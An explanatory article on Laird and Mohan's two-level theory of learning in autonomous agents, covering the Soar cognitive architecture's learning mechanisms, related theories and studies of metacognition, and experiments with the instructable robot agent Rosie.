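# Laird and Mohan's "Learning Fast and Slow": two levels of learning in autonomous agents

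## The paper and the architecture behind it

In *Learning Fast and Slow* (2018), John Laird and Shiwali Mohan proposed a two-level theory of how an autonomous agent, human or artificial, learns over a long existence. Level 1 consists of automatic learning mechanisms that are built into the agent and that it can neither start nor stop. Level 2 consists of strategies that the agent chooses, using what it knows, to give those mechanisms something to learn from. Their simplest example is a person memorising a phone number. The person decides to repeat the number, aloud or silently, but cannot store it at will. The repetition supplies experiences that memory consolidates automatically.

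Laird was a professor of computer science at the University of Michigan, and Mohan worked at PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center. Their five-page paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI-18, the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It won second place in the conference's Blue Sky Ideas track. According to the Computing Research Association's *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-18* (2018), the track's purpose was to present visions that might lead researchers to new problems, applications or methods.

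Laird and Mohan's paper proposes a framework and reports no new experiment. The one working system in it, a robot agent called Rosie, comes from their earlier research. In a short summary that Wright (2018) published in *Great Innovative Idea*, Laird hoped the framework would influence how people design learning in AI agents. Mohan and Laird returned to the thesis six years later in a two-page paper with the same main title, *Learning Fast and Slow* (2024), and wrote that it drew on their experience of building agents with complex learning behaviour. Most of that experience came from one system, Soar, and the theory is hard to follow without knowing roughly how Soar works.

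### Architecture and knowledge

Soar is a cognitive architecture, the fixed, task-independent machinery of a mind or agent, including its memories, decision procedure and learning mechanisms. Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s, and Laird still leads its development. Everything that differs from one Soar agent to another, such as the rules of a game or the map of a building, counts as knowledge. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Laird explains that every Soar agent runs the same program, written in C and C++. People who build agents write rules and facts for the program to work on but do not change its code, and the agents have no access to the code either.

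The separation also explains the phone number example. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird compares Soar with ACT-R, an older architecture that psychologists use mainly to model human behaviour. Both keep numerical records about the items in their memories. One of these is activation, which rises when the agent has used an item recently or often. Higher activation makes the item easier to retrieve. The architecture computes these numbers, and an agent's rules can neither read nor change them. Laird describes a "wall" between the numbers and the data that the rules can use. An agent can, however, rehearse an item, and the architecture then raises the item's activation as a side effect. The agent therefore influences its memory only through its behaviour, the relation that Laird and Mohan turned into a general theory.

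### Soar's memories and its decision cycle

Working memory holds what the agent currently perceives, its goals, what it has worked out so far and what it has just recalled. Soar represents all of this as a network of labelled links, such as one that connects a robot to the room it is in.

Soar has three long-term memories in addition to working memory. Procedural memory holds skills as if-then rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds past experiences. If somebody asks when you last saw your mother's sister, to adapt an example of Laird's, semantic memory supplies who she is and episodic memory supplies the occasion. Rules act automatically whenever their conditions match the contents of working memory. Soar searches the other two memories with a cue, a partial description of the item needed, and retrieves the best match. Soar doesn't keep every fact permanently in working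 memory, although that would be simpler, because the computation needed to match rules against it grows too quickly with its size.

The unit of decision in Soar is the operator, an action that may be internal (add two numbers) or external (drive forward). Soar selects and applies operators in a cycle of five phases:

1. **Input.** New perceptions, and anything retrieved from long-term memory, enter working memory.
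2. **Elaboration.** All matching rules fire in parallel. Some draw inferences, for instance that an object is near enough to pick up. Others propose operators or evaluate the proposals.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads the evaluations, which Soar's developers call preferences, and picks one operator. A preference can rank one operator above another, reject an operator outright or give it a number.
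4. **Application.** Rules for the chosen operator carry it out by changing working memory.
5. **Output.** Commands go to the motors and to the other modules.

An agent needs to complete this loop in about 50 milliseconds to keep up with its surroundings, and Laird reports that Soar completes it in that time with millions of items in long-term memory.

Sometimes the rules do not determine what to do. They may propose no operator, propose several without giving sufficient reason to prefer one, or select an operator that no rule can carry out. Soar treats each of these as an impasse and automatically opens a substate, a separate workspace for reasoning about the problem. The agent can see the whole original situation from there, and it selects and applies operators by the same cycle as before. It can plan, search its memories or ask a person for help. An impasse inside the substate opens another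 substate below it.

This kind of reasoning takes longer than firing a rule, so an agent short of time can stop and choose at random. A change in the environment can also end the reasoning early. For example, if an agent building a tower is working out which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, only one proposal remains. Soar selects it and removes the substate before the reasoning is finished.

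### Chunking

When the agent finishes reasoning in a substate, Soar can use chunking to convert that reasoning into a rule that gives the same result at once the next time. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, presented chunking as a general learning mechanism that acquires rules from experience in pursuing goals.

For example, a robot in a hall might need to reach the kitchen. Its rules propose two operators, one for the left door and one for the right, but no rule creates a preference between them. This is an impasse, so Soar opens a substate, where the robot looks ahead using its internal model of what each operator does. It simulates each choice in turn and predicts that the left door leads to an office and the right door to the kitchen. A rule in the substate detects that the goal has been reached in the simulation and creates a preference that marks the right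 door as the best choice. This preference applies to the original decision, so the impasse ends and the robot sets off.

As soon as that preference appears, Soar builds the new rule by tracing backwards from the rule that created the preference. It collects the facts that rule tested and saves as conditions those that already held in the original situation: the goal was the kitchen, and the right-hand door was among the proposals. Another fact, the robot's imagined arrival in the kitchen, existed only in the substate, so Soar goes back to the rule that produced it. That rule had tested two more facts about the original situation, that the robot was in the hall and that the right-hand door led from the hall to the kitchen. Soar adds these as conditions too, and the trace ends because no substate facts remain.

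The finished rule is roughly that if the robot is in the hall, the goal is the kitchen, a door leads from the hall to the kitchen, and going through that door is an available operator, then that operator is best. The rule leaves out the office behind the left door and the colour of the walls because the result didn't depend on them. The next time the robot is in this position, the rule fires during elaboration, so there is no impasse.

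How far the rule carries over to other rooms depends on the reasoning behind it. Current versions of Soar replace "hall" or "kitchen" with a variable if the original rules would have worked equally well with another room. Earlier versions kept many of the specific values. Soar's manual page *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 but needs only 8, which are more general, under version 9.6. A chunk is only as correct as the reasoning it summarises, so if the robot's map has the doors the wrong way round, chunking will preserve the mistake.

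Chunking is also limited to reasoning that would come out the same way every time, so Soar does not use it where numerical preferences decided a step in the substate. It also seems to be faster than human learning. Soar acquires a usable rule in one pass, whereas ACT-R must learn a rule repeatedly before it displaces older ones. Laird acknowledges that close models of human skill learning required a modified Soar, in which rules also took several repetitions. The standard release leaves chunking off until the designer enables it, but chunking is still not a deliberate strategy in Laird and Mohan's sense, because once it is on, the agent learns without deciding to.

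### Reinforcement learning

Chunking can only record conclusions that the agent was able to reach by thinking. Reinforcement learning covers the cases where it has to act and see what happens. Soar attaches a number to an operator in a given situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from choosing it, and corrects the number after each choice. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, another page of the manual, gives the correction, which amounts to this:

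Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

- Q is the current estimate for the operator that the agent has just chosen.
- r is the reward that arrives afterwards.
- Q′ is the estimate for the operator that the agent chooses next, in the new situation.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

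Suppose Q = 2, r = 1, Q′ = 5, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The reward plus the discounted value of what comes next is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. This is 3.5 above the old estimate, and the agent moves a tenth of the way, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. A second experience with the same r and Q′ would raise it to 2.665. The estimate gets close to 5.5 only after many such updates.

When several rules contribute to one estimate, Soar divides the change equally among them. If one rule had supplied 1.5 of the original 2 and another 0.5, each would gain 0.175. The formula needs Q′, so Soar can't correct an operator's estimate until the agent selects the next operator. Soar does this automatically, without the agent having to decide to do it. Laird and Mohan give this type of update, called temporal-difference learning, as an example of Level 1. As with chunking, the designer has to switch it on. Soar's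 command reference lists it as off by default, with a learning rate of 0.3.

The learned numbers influence a choice only when the agent's other preferences leave it open. Laird points out that this is useful for a robot learning to approach an object, because a rule against collisions can protect it from the start while it learns by trial and error only whether to turn or drive forward. The reward usually comes from rules too, such as one that creates a positive reward when the robot picks up the object. This is convenient for tasks the designer foresaw, but for a new task somebody has to supply new reward rules or the agent has to learn them, and the automatic update doesn't help with that.

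### Episodic memory

The third mechanism automatically stores snapshots of working memory in chronological order, without reasoning or computing values. Laird describes Soar as storing a new episode after each decision. Soar's manual page *Episodic Memory* lists this as one of two settings. By default, Soar stores an episode whenever the agent issues a new output command.

A snapshot covers the original situation but not any substates. For the robot in the hall, it would include the goal and the two doors, but not the imagined visits to the office and the kitchen. To save space, Soar records only what has changed since the previous episode. The store still keeps growing, and retrieving old episodes gradually slows.

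The agent controls recall from episodic memory, but not storage. It supplies a cue, and Soar retrieves the episode that fits best, favouring recent ones. The agent can then step forwards or backwards to replay what happened. Episodic memory never generalises on its own, but it keeps details whose importance was not clear at the time, so the agent can reason about them later. Chunking creates any rules that result from that reasoning. Facts are the exception in Soar, because the agent must deliberately store them in semantic memory.

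### The Standard Model of the Mind

Laird and Mohan based their first level on both Soar and the Standard Model of the Mind, an attempt to write down what researchers agree on about human-like minds. According to USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* page, the model began at a 2013 meeting, where a summary talk produced unexpected agreement among people who had long built competing systems. Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom turned that summary into an article in 2017, and the model's supporters later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition.

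Laird and Mohan assume that all learning is incremental and happens online, while the agent is acting. They also assume that it happens automatically, as a side effect of what the agent does, and that learning over longer periods accumulates from learning over short ones, with no separate mechanism.

These assumptions record a consensus, and critics have asked how much it proves. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object to a "glaring omission" in the model and question its standards of evidence for convergence, though they accept that both problems may be solvable. The second objection has some force. The model grew out of similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, but the three designs did not arise independently, since Rosenbloom helped create Soar before developing Sigma. The organisers of the 2017 symposium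 expected people to dispute the model and find gaps in it.

If we accept these assumptions, we have to explain why studying works. A student who spends a month preparing for an exam learns far more than one who doesn't, yet in the model both have the same automatic learning mechanisms, making the same kind of small changes from moment to moment. The difference must then lie in the experiences that the first student arranges to have. Laird and Mohan's second level is a theory of how agents arrange such experiences.

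## The two levels and the line between them

### What belongs to each level

Laird and Mohan classify a learning mechanism by its place in the agent. An innate, automatic mechanism belongs to Level 1, whether it works on raw perception, statistics about simple features or structured descriptions that the agent produces by reasoning. Their examples of Level 1 learning from psychology include classical and operant conditioning, rote learning and habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus.

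A Level 2 strategy is a task that the agent adopts in order to learn. A student who writes word pairs on index cards and tests herself with them is using one, as is a basketball player who practises three-point shots. The agent can use any of its abilities to carry out the strategy, such as planning, conversation or analogy. Like other tasks, the strategy takes time and attention, so the agent may postpone it, interrupt it for something more urgent or give it up. Level 1 learning continues throughout. Level 2 has no learning mechanism of its own and works only by changing what the agent experiences, including what it recalls and imagines.

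*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits this definition well. A one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item, and its instructor tells it to improve. The robot deliberately recalls the episode step by step and detects that it keeps returning to the same situation, because it closes the door and immediately opens it again. It then imagines having stored one item while others remain on the counter, and this time it chooses not to close the door. Its procedural learning mechanism automatically records that choice for similar situations in future.

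Level 2 strategies are knowledge, so an agent can learn them too. A person may notice that rehearsal helps, copy a friend's method or follow a teacher's advice without knowing why it works. Laird and Mohan suggest that many of the most effective strategies are not obvious, because they exploit subtle strengths and weaknesses of Level 1 mechanisms that researchers had to discover by experiment. One example is retrieval practice, trying to recall material without looking at it.

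### An experiment on retrieval practice

In the second experiment of Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke's well-known 2006 paper, *Test-Enhanced Learning*, 180 undergraduates worked on a short science passage for four consecutive five-minute periods. One group read it in all four. Another read it in the first three and wrote down everything they could remember in the last. The third group read it only in the first period and tried to recall it in the other three, with no feedback. Half of each group took a final recall test five minutes later, and the other half took it a week later.

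| Activity in the four periods | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four of reading | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

Students who only read got through the passage about 14 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for those who mostly practised recall. They did better after five minutes, but a week later they were 21 percentage points behind. They had also been the most confident that they would remember the passage, so a student who judged the methods by how well they seemed to be working would probably have picked the wrong one.

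The results fit Laird and Mohan's account of why studying works but do not prove it, because Roediger and Karpicke were not testing whether deliberate study has a separate learning mechanism. They also chose the students' activities, so the experiment shows the effects of following a strategy but not how students choose one.

### Cases near the line

Laird and Mohan add several categories for learning that involves more than one agent's mechanisms and strategies.

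| Level | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Whatever creates the Level 1 mechanisms | Evolution; the designers of an artificial agent |
| 1 | Innate, automatic learning mechanisms | Conditioning; updates in reinforcement learning |
| 1+ | Innate drives that lead to useful experiences | Play; curiosity |
| 2 | Strategies adopted in order to learn | Rehearsal; practice; study |
| 2+ | Learning experiences that other agents initiate | Teaching; mentoring |
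| 3 | Deliberate attempts to change Level 1 mechanisms | Rest; exercise; stimulants |

Laird and Mohan do not count gathering information for the problem at hand as Level 2. A traveller who checks a departure board to catch a train may still remember the platform the next day, but that is a by-product. If she memorised the timetable for future journeys, she would be using a Level 2 strategy. The classification therefore depends on her goal, and an observer who saw only her behaviour might get it wrong.

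The distinction between the levels is harder to apply when an agent has two goals. A student solving an assigned problem, for example, may want both the mark and the skill. Laird and Mohan allow an agent to mix a learning strategy with another task, but they give no rule for when a mixed activity counts as Level 2. The first learning opportunity they list is also hard to classify. It arises when an agent lacks knowledge for its current task. If the agent asks someone for that knowledge, it is gathering information for the task and may also be learning for later.

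The 2025 proposal helps to explain why this boundary is blurred. Laird and colleagues list deliberate learning as a form of metacognition, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning, memory or learning. Some architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, have separate modules for metacognition. In the proposal, metacognition uses the same memories and decision cycle as any other reasoning and differs only in what it is about. If that is right, nothing in the agent's structure separates a Level 2 strategy from an ordinary task, and we should expect intermediate cases. The line between Level 1 and Level 2 should be firmer, because it separates the architecture from the agent's knowledge.

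Young animals learn a lot from play, but Laird and Mohan consider it a stretch to say that the animals have an explicit goal to learn, so they class play as Level 1+. They also class imitation as Level 1+ if the agent imitates because doing so is innately pleasant, but as Level 2 if it copies an expert in order to acquire a skill. Standard Soar has little that corresponds to Level 1+. Laird reports that it has no built-in intrinsic reward, the kind that could make an agent curious, although an experimental version derived one from emotional appraisals of the agent's situation.

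A good teacher can supply the learning strategy by arranging experiences for a pupil who uses only Level 1. Laird and Mohan hesitate to call teaching a separate level because it isn't a property of the individual agent. They also think a pupil probably needs Level 2 to get the most out of being taught.

Level 3, like Level 2, aims to improve learning, but it acts on the learning mechanisms themselves. A student who revises in the evening is using Level 2, because she gives her memory more to work on. If she goes to bed early to make her memory work better, she is using Level 3. Laird and Mohan are unsure how this applies to artificial agents, and their only example is a robot in the television series *Westworld* who raises her own intelligence. Soar agents have little ability to change how they learn. Laird notes that they cannot change even the learning rate for reinforcement learning, which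 Soar fixes when the agent starts.

### Two awkward cases in Soar

Soar's semantic memory, which stores facts, is an exception to the principle that an agent cannot learn something by choosing to. According to the *Semantic Memory* page of the current Soar manual, a rule can place a store command in working memory with the item to be saved, and Soar is then guaranteed to write the item to long-term memory. The agent doesn't have to rehearse the item, as a person would a phone number. Storing a new version of an existing fact replaces the old one, so any details left out are lost.

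In 2018, Laird and Mohan called the problem a "temporary anomaly" and wrote that they were looking for automatic mechanisms to replace deliberate storage. Four years later, Laird still listed semantic learning among the kinds of architectural learning Soar lacked, and the manual still describes the store command.

In March 2026 the programmer kimjune01 (2026) proposed a partial solution in *epmem*. Optional code would scan episodic memory, every 100 episodes by default, and copy simple values that had stayed unchanged for at least 10 episodes into semantic memory, without any decision by the agent. The programmer withdrew the proposal in April, writing that Laird had rejected its premise at a meeting. By this account, Laird objected that the two memories have completely different data structures and that the agent fills semantic memory from working memory by deliberate action. This is a second-hand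 report about one design, so it doesn't show that Laird has given up on other forms of automatic semantic learning, but it does suggest that a replacement was not close.

The anomaly matters because agents keep so much in semantic memory. Laird mentions maps, word meanings and the structures of tasks that a robot has learned from instruction. The theory can still hold for people, who have no store command, but as a description of Soar it needs an exception for most of the facts an agent learns.

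Episodic memory poses a smaller problem. Storage is automatic, but Laird writes that an agent can control which aspects of a situation it stores, usually to leave out low-level sensory data that changes constantly. That would give the agent some power to refuse to learn. According to Soar's manual, however, the user specifies what to exclude. If so, the designer makes the choice at Level 0, and the definition of Level 1 still holds. An agent could still influence the record indirectly, which is the kind of influence Level 2 is supposed to have. Episodes cover the original situation but not the substates, so an agent could get a conclusion recorded by copying it out of a substate.

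### Fast and slow

Laird and Mohan took their title from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Kahneman's System 1 is quick, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. Laird and Mohan see Level 1 as automatic, like System 1, and Level 2 as using System 2 thinking to generate experiences. However, Level 2 depends on Level 1 to retain anything.

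Speed doesn't separate the levels neatly either, partly because "fast" can mean that each step takes little time or that the learner needs few examples. A reinforcement learning update is fast in the first sense, but an agent may need thousands of trials to learn a good policy. Other Level 1 mechanisms are fast in both senses. People and animals learn some things from a single experience, apparently without any strategy, and Soar does the same through chunking. Laird and Mohan warn against directly comparing how fast people and AI systems learn, because people start with a great deal of knowledge and the systems often start with none.

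Level 2 strategies usually take minutes or hours. But someone who spends five minutes having a new concept explained may learn it in that one lesson, and may be able to apply it to unfamiliar situations. The strategy needs few examples because it can combine knowledge from several sources before Level 1 records the result.

Laird later found that even Kahneman's distinction was hard to map onto Soar. One option is to assign memory retrieval and other architectural processing to System 1, and reasoning in substates to System 2. But Kahneman's examples of System 1 include adding two numbers and reading a billboard, which in Soar take several decisions and several retrievals from memory. Another option is to count everything done without a substate as System 1, which Laird calls "overly simplistic". Practice complicates the mapping further, because chunking turns reasoning in substates into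 rules and can therefore move a task from slow thinking to fast thinking. Chunking itself remains a Level 1 mechanism.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about a different division, between learning from static data and learning from interaction. It treats Kahneman's systems as modes of inference that are arguably independent of modes of learning. For example, a system can learn from fixed data directly or after running simulations, and it can learn from actions it chose by reflex or by planning. Laird and Mohan's levels are only partly independent of Kahneman's systems. Level 1 learns from both quick reactions and slow reasoning, but a Level 2 strategy involves deliberate thought by definition.

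### Taatgen's levels

Niels Taatgen, a cognitive scientist at the University of Groningen, had already proposed another way to divide learning into levels. In *Cognitive Architectures* (2017), he was responding to the Standard Model of the Mind, and so to the assumptions behind the two-level theory, which appeared the following year.

Taatgen calls designs such as Soar and ACT-R horizontal, because they choose one level of description as the architecture. They treat everything below it as implementation and everything above it as knowledge. Taatgen prefers a series of levels, each with its own kind of learning:

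- individual neurons (about 1 millisecond)
- clusters of neurons (10 milliseconds)
- primitive operations, such as comparing two patterns (50 milliseconds)
- operators (500 milliseconds)
- goals (5 seconds)
- tasks (more than 10 seconds)
- social behaviour (more than a minute)

The times refer to performance. Levels that perform faster learn more slowly. Neural networks need huge numbers of training cycles, while a person can learn a task from one instruction. Learning builds each unit by combining smaller ones from the level below, and a separate tuning process determines which units are kept.

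Taatgen illustrates this with experiments in which people receive a new instruction on every trial. One instruction is "same, sweet, left index", followed by the words "grape" and "apple". The participant must press with the left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" is the same for both words. Each of the three parts of the instruction has four possibilities, which makes 64 tasks. In Taatgen's model, a person performs a new task by linking three goals they already have, so a single exposure is enough.

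This gives a reason for the pattern Laird and Mohan describe. Learning at the top is fast because slow learning lower down has already supplied the parts. But the two schemes classify the same behaviour differently. The participant assembles the task to answer the current trial, not to remember it, so this assembly would not count as Level 2 no matter how high it ranks in Taatgen's series.

Taatgen also objects that Soar learns new rules by reasoning with existing ones, which leaves the origin of the first rules unexplained. In practice, the person building the model writes them. The objection applies to the two-level theory too, because Laird and Mohan say that agents learn Level 2 strategies through Level 1 but do not explain how an agent with no knowledge would reach its first strategy. Taatgen proposes building the rules from smaller operations, but this is a research programme, and its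 example starts with the necessary goals already in place.

### Do only humans have Level 2?

Laird and Mohan suggest that Level 2 may be unique to humans. They evidently mean among living things, since they attribute it to their own robot agent. They argue that people can reflect on how they learn, devise better methods and pass them on, whereas animals seem to lack many or all of these abilities, or to have them to a lesser degree. They offer no experimental evidence.

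Research on children suggests that even humans take years to develop deliberate practice. In *Practicing for the Future* (2018), Melissa Brinums, Kana Imuta and Thomas Suddendorf studied 120 children aged four to seven. The children learned that they would be tested on one game, and then had time to play with several. Six- and seven-year-olds tended to practise the right game without prompting, and they understood what practice was for. Five-year-olds showed some of this ability and four-year-olds showed little sign of it. We would expect this pattern if Level 2 strategies are learned, but it could also reflect a developing ability to imagine the future.

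Animals can do at least part of what Level 2 requires. In Robert Hampton's 2001 study, *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, two monkeys could decline a memory test and take a smaller but certain reward. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not avoid, which suggests that they could tell to some extent whether they remembered. Some researchers favour a simpler explanation, in which animals learn to respond to cues such as their own hesitation.

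In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace tested monkeys that had to touch pictures in the correct order. The monkeys could ask for hints, but they got a less attractive reward if they did. They asked for fewer hints as they learned the sequence. The hints also helped with the trial in progress, so by Laird and Mohan's test the monkeys may only have been gathering information, even though they looked like they were taking charge of their own learning.

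These studies weaken the argument that animals lack metacognition, but they do not show an animal practising in order to do better later. The children's experiment suggests how to test for this. An animal would have to choose to practise a skill it will need later, even though practising brings no immediate reward and a more rewarding activity is available. The skill would also have to be one that its species does not practise by instinct, because otherwise the behaviour could be play, which is Level 1+.

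## How the levels work together in the robot agent Rosie

In interactive task learning, an agent learns what a new task is and how to do it by interacting naturally with a teacher. It has to find out what the goal is, which objects are involved and when to take each action, preferably from a single lesson. Laird's group at Michigan built Rosie for this purpose, and Laird and Mohan use it as their main example of the two levels. Rosie learns tasks by combining Soar's ordinary learning mechanisms with knowledge, written by its designers, about how to interpret and respond to instructions. It has no separate module for learning tasks.

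Laird and Mohan divide the use of a Level 2 strategy into four phases: the agent notices an opportunity to learn, selects a strategy, carries it out and uses the result. Their earlier paper, *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014), describes a lesson that includes all four phases, in which they taught Rosie to store objects in a pantry. Rosie controlled a robotic arm above a table of foam blocks, where four marked locations stood for a pantry, a stove, a table and a garbage bin. It could already pick up blocks, put them down, and open and close the pantry, and it had models that predicted the effects of these actions, but it did not know what "store" meant.

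### From a command to a question

The instructor types "Store the red cylinder". Rosie creates an entry for the new verb and searches semantic memory for the task's goal. It finds nothing, so it reaches an impasse.

Laird and Mohan write that an agent might also notice an opportunity to learn when it meets something unexpected, comes across a book or a helpful observer, or remembers that practice has helped before. Rosie responds only to gaps and conflicts in its knowledge and to unexpected or novel situations, so it does not look for something to practise when its work is going well.

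Next the agent has to decide how to respond. Laird and Mohan point out that an agent in a hurry may do better to act on an uncertain guess than to learn. Rosie never compares these options and always asks the instructor when part of a task's definition is missing. Here it asks for the goal, and the instructor replies that the red cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. Rosie imagines a situation in which both conditions hold and verifies that it satisfies the goal. Chunking turns the verification into a rule for recognising when a storing task is finished.

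Rosie now knows what to achieve but not how. It has a different fixed policy for this kind of gap. It first simulates sequences of actions up to a preset length, and if none reaches the goal, it asks what to do next. In this lesson the instructor told it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry. Rosie carried out each instruction as it came, while episodic memory recorded what happened. If it had not known how to "move" an object, it would have learned that task before continuing with this one.

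### Working out why the instructions worked

The cylinder is now in the pantry, but Rosie still lacks general knowledge of when to take each action. It gets this knowledge from retrospective analysis:

1. Rosie retrieves from episodic memory the situation in which it asked for instruction, and works out what the goal requires there.
2. It recalls the first instructed action, opening the pantry, and uses its model of that action to predict the result.
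3. It checks whether the predicted situation satisfies the goal. If not, it recalls the next instruction and predicts again from there. Where it already has a rule for the imagined situation, it uses the rule.
4. When the simulation reaches the goal, chunking turns the reasoning into rules for choosing the actions.

One of the resulting rules is roughly that if the task is to store an object and the object is in the open pantry, Rosie should close the pantry. The rule does not include the positions of the other blocks. This approach, called explanation-based learning, can generalise from a single example if the agent knows enough to explain why the example succeeded.

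Rosie also must decide which objects it can replace with others. It treats an object named in the command as replaceable and an object that appears only in the goal or the instructions as fixed. It can therefore replace the cylinder with any object but must always use the pantry. This works for the lesson above, but Mohan and Laird acknowledge that Rosie could not learn to store eggs in one place and rice in another.

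In this lesson, storing the episodes and building the rules belong to Level 1, while deciding to replay the episodes belongs to Level 2. The replay is a better example of Level 2 than Rosie's questions. When Rosie asks what to do next, it may only be gathering information for its current task. The replay begins after the task is complete, so it can only help with future tasks. Rosie always starts the replay immediately after a success that depended on instruction.

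The way Rosie learns task definitions doesn't fit the division between the two levels so well. Laird and Mohan attribute this learning to Soar's fixed Level 1 mechanisms, combined with Rosie's knowledge of how to interpret language. But Rosie keeps the goal and structure of each task in semantic memory, so the stored definitions depend on Soar's deliberate store command.

In the last phase, the agent uses what it has learned. Soar makes new rules available at once, so Rosie can store another object without repeating the lesson. Laird and Mohan suggest that an agent could also test its new knowledge on similar tasks and return to the first phase if it found a mistake. They do not report that Rosie sought out such tests.

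### How much carries over to other tasks

Mohan and Laird taught Rosie seven tasks: placing, moving, discarding, storing, stacking, cooking and serving. They ran the experiments in simulation and repeated a representative sample on the real arm and got consistent results. In one experiment, they switched off Rosie's search so that it depended on instruction, and gave it commands with randomly chosen objects and starting situations. The "place" task had 128 possible commands. After six episodes, Rosie needed only one interaction per episode.

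Laird and Mohan also taught all seven tasks in sequence and compared a version of Rosie that kept its earlier knowledge with one they reset after each task. The version that kept its knowledge needed fewer interactions wherever tasks shared parts. For example, stacking involves several rounds of picking up and putting down, and once Rosie has learned "place", it already has a name and a procedure for each round.

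A third experiment varied how far ahead Rosie searched while learning to store an object. Longer searches took more computation but reduced the number of questions Rosie asked. With a limit of four steps, Rosie found the whole solution and did not need to ask for any actions. Mohan and Laird planned to let Rosie compare the expected effort of searching and asking. Four years later, Laird and Mohan reported that Rosie still did not reason about the best way to learn.

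The most detailed measurements of transfer come from games. In *Learning General and Efficient Representations of Novel Games Through Interactive Instruction*, Kirk and Laird (2016) extended Rosie so that a teacher could define new concepts in terms of earlier ones. For instance, a teacher might explain that a player can move a free red block onto a clear location. If Rosie doesn't know "free", it asks for a definition, which it can then use in other games. It also asks the teacher to set up an example of each concept and immediately checks the definition against it.

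Kirk and Laird used scripts to teach Rosie 17 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, the Tower of Hanoi and a small version of Othello, in 3,000 random orders. Rosie learned them all correctly. The number of words needed to teach a game fell by up to a factor of about three when Rosie had already learned related ones. The number hardly changed for puzzles such as Frogs and Toads, which had little in common with the rest. The scripts left out any concept Rosie had already learned, so the reduction assumes a teacher who keeps perfect track of what Rosie has learned.

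Rosie first interprets a stored definition step by step, and chunking converts that work into rules. In the same study, the rules were about 20 times faster on average than step-by-step interpretation and took no more than 40 milliseconds to match all of a game's concepts at the start of play. Accumulated knowledge slowed Rosie only slightly. In the worst case, the time to process the lessons for Frogs and Toads rose from 1,000 to 1,104 milliseconds.

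Earlier knowledge can also mislead. *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) gave the example of "clear", which meant "uncovered" in one puzzle and "unmarked" in another. When Rosie met the word in a third puzzle, it built both interpretations and found that they allowed different numbers of moves. It asked the teacher how many moves there were and kept the interpretation that matched the answer. If the numbers had been equal, it would have looked for a difference in the supporting concepts, and then asked for a new example. These were individual cases, so we can't tell from them how often the method succeeds. The 2019 study also tested transfer without such ambiguity, using 40 games in 1,000 random orders. Rosie again learned every game correctly, and the number of words needed for Killer Sudoku fell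 by more than a factor of three.

Laird and Mohan put Rosie's total at over thirty games and puzzles in 2018, although the 2016 paper they cited had tested only 17. The total had reached about 60 by the 2020 conference talk *Recent Research on the Soar Cognitive Architecture and Interactive Task Learning*. These totals somewhat overstate the variety, because the 40 games counted in 2019 included three versions of the Tower of Hanoi and four sliding-tile puzzles.

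### When Rosie cannot explain a success

Retrospective analysis needs a goal and good models of the actions, and some tasks lack one or the other. Mininger and Laird (2018), in *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, addressed this with a simulated mobile robot in an office building. In one lesson, an instructor taught Rosie to lead a tour by sending it to two rooms in turn and giving it a sentence to say in each, but never stated a goal. Without a goal to explain the steps, Rosie recorded all four as a procedure to repeat in order.

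The second lesson was to deliver a package to a man called David. The goal was for David to be holding the package, but Mininger and Laird had removed Rosie's model of picking things up, so its search failed and it asked for help. After the instructor told it to pick up the package, Rosie planned the rest by itself. It then worked backwards through the episode. It learned general rules for finding David and giving him the package, because it could explain why those actions achieved the goal. It stored the pick-up as a fixed first step because it could not explain that action.

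Mininger and Laird then described a later request to deliver a soda to someone else when there was no soda in the room. Rosie could use its search to work out that it had to find one first. They presented these lessons as demonstrations and did not measure how often the method works. Rosie transferred what it had learned only between variations of one task, such as delivering different objects to different people.

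The 2018 version of Rosie could not learn procedures with loops or conditions. *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022) showed Rosie learning both as part of a patrol of a simulated barracks.

### What the designers supplied

Rosie's designers wrote all the strategies in these experiments. They decided that Rosie should ask for missing definitions, search before asking for advice, and replay successes it had achieved through instruction. Laird and Mohan call its way of acquiring definitions "single-minded". Rosie did not learn any of these strategies or compare them to choose the best one for the situation. The experiments therefore do not test whether agents can learn Level 2 strategies through Level 1 or improve their choice among them, which are both important parts of the theory.

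They do support the narrower claim that hand-written strategies can produce lasting and fairly general knowledge using mechanisms not designed specifically for instruction. Even this result depends on favourable conditions. Rosie understands only a restricted form of English, and Mohan and Laird (2014) and Kirk and Laird (2016) both assumed that the teacher makes no mistakes. A teacher's mistakes could do lasting damage, because chunking would preserve them.

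### A language model as another source of knowledge

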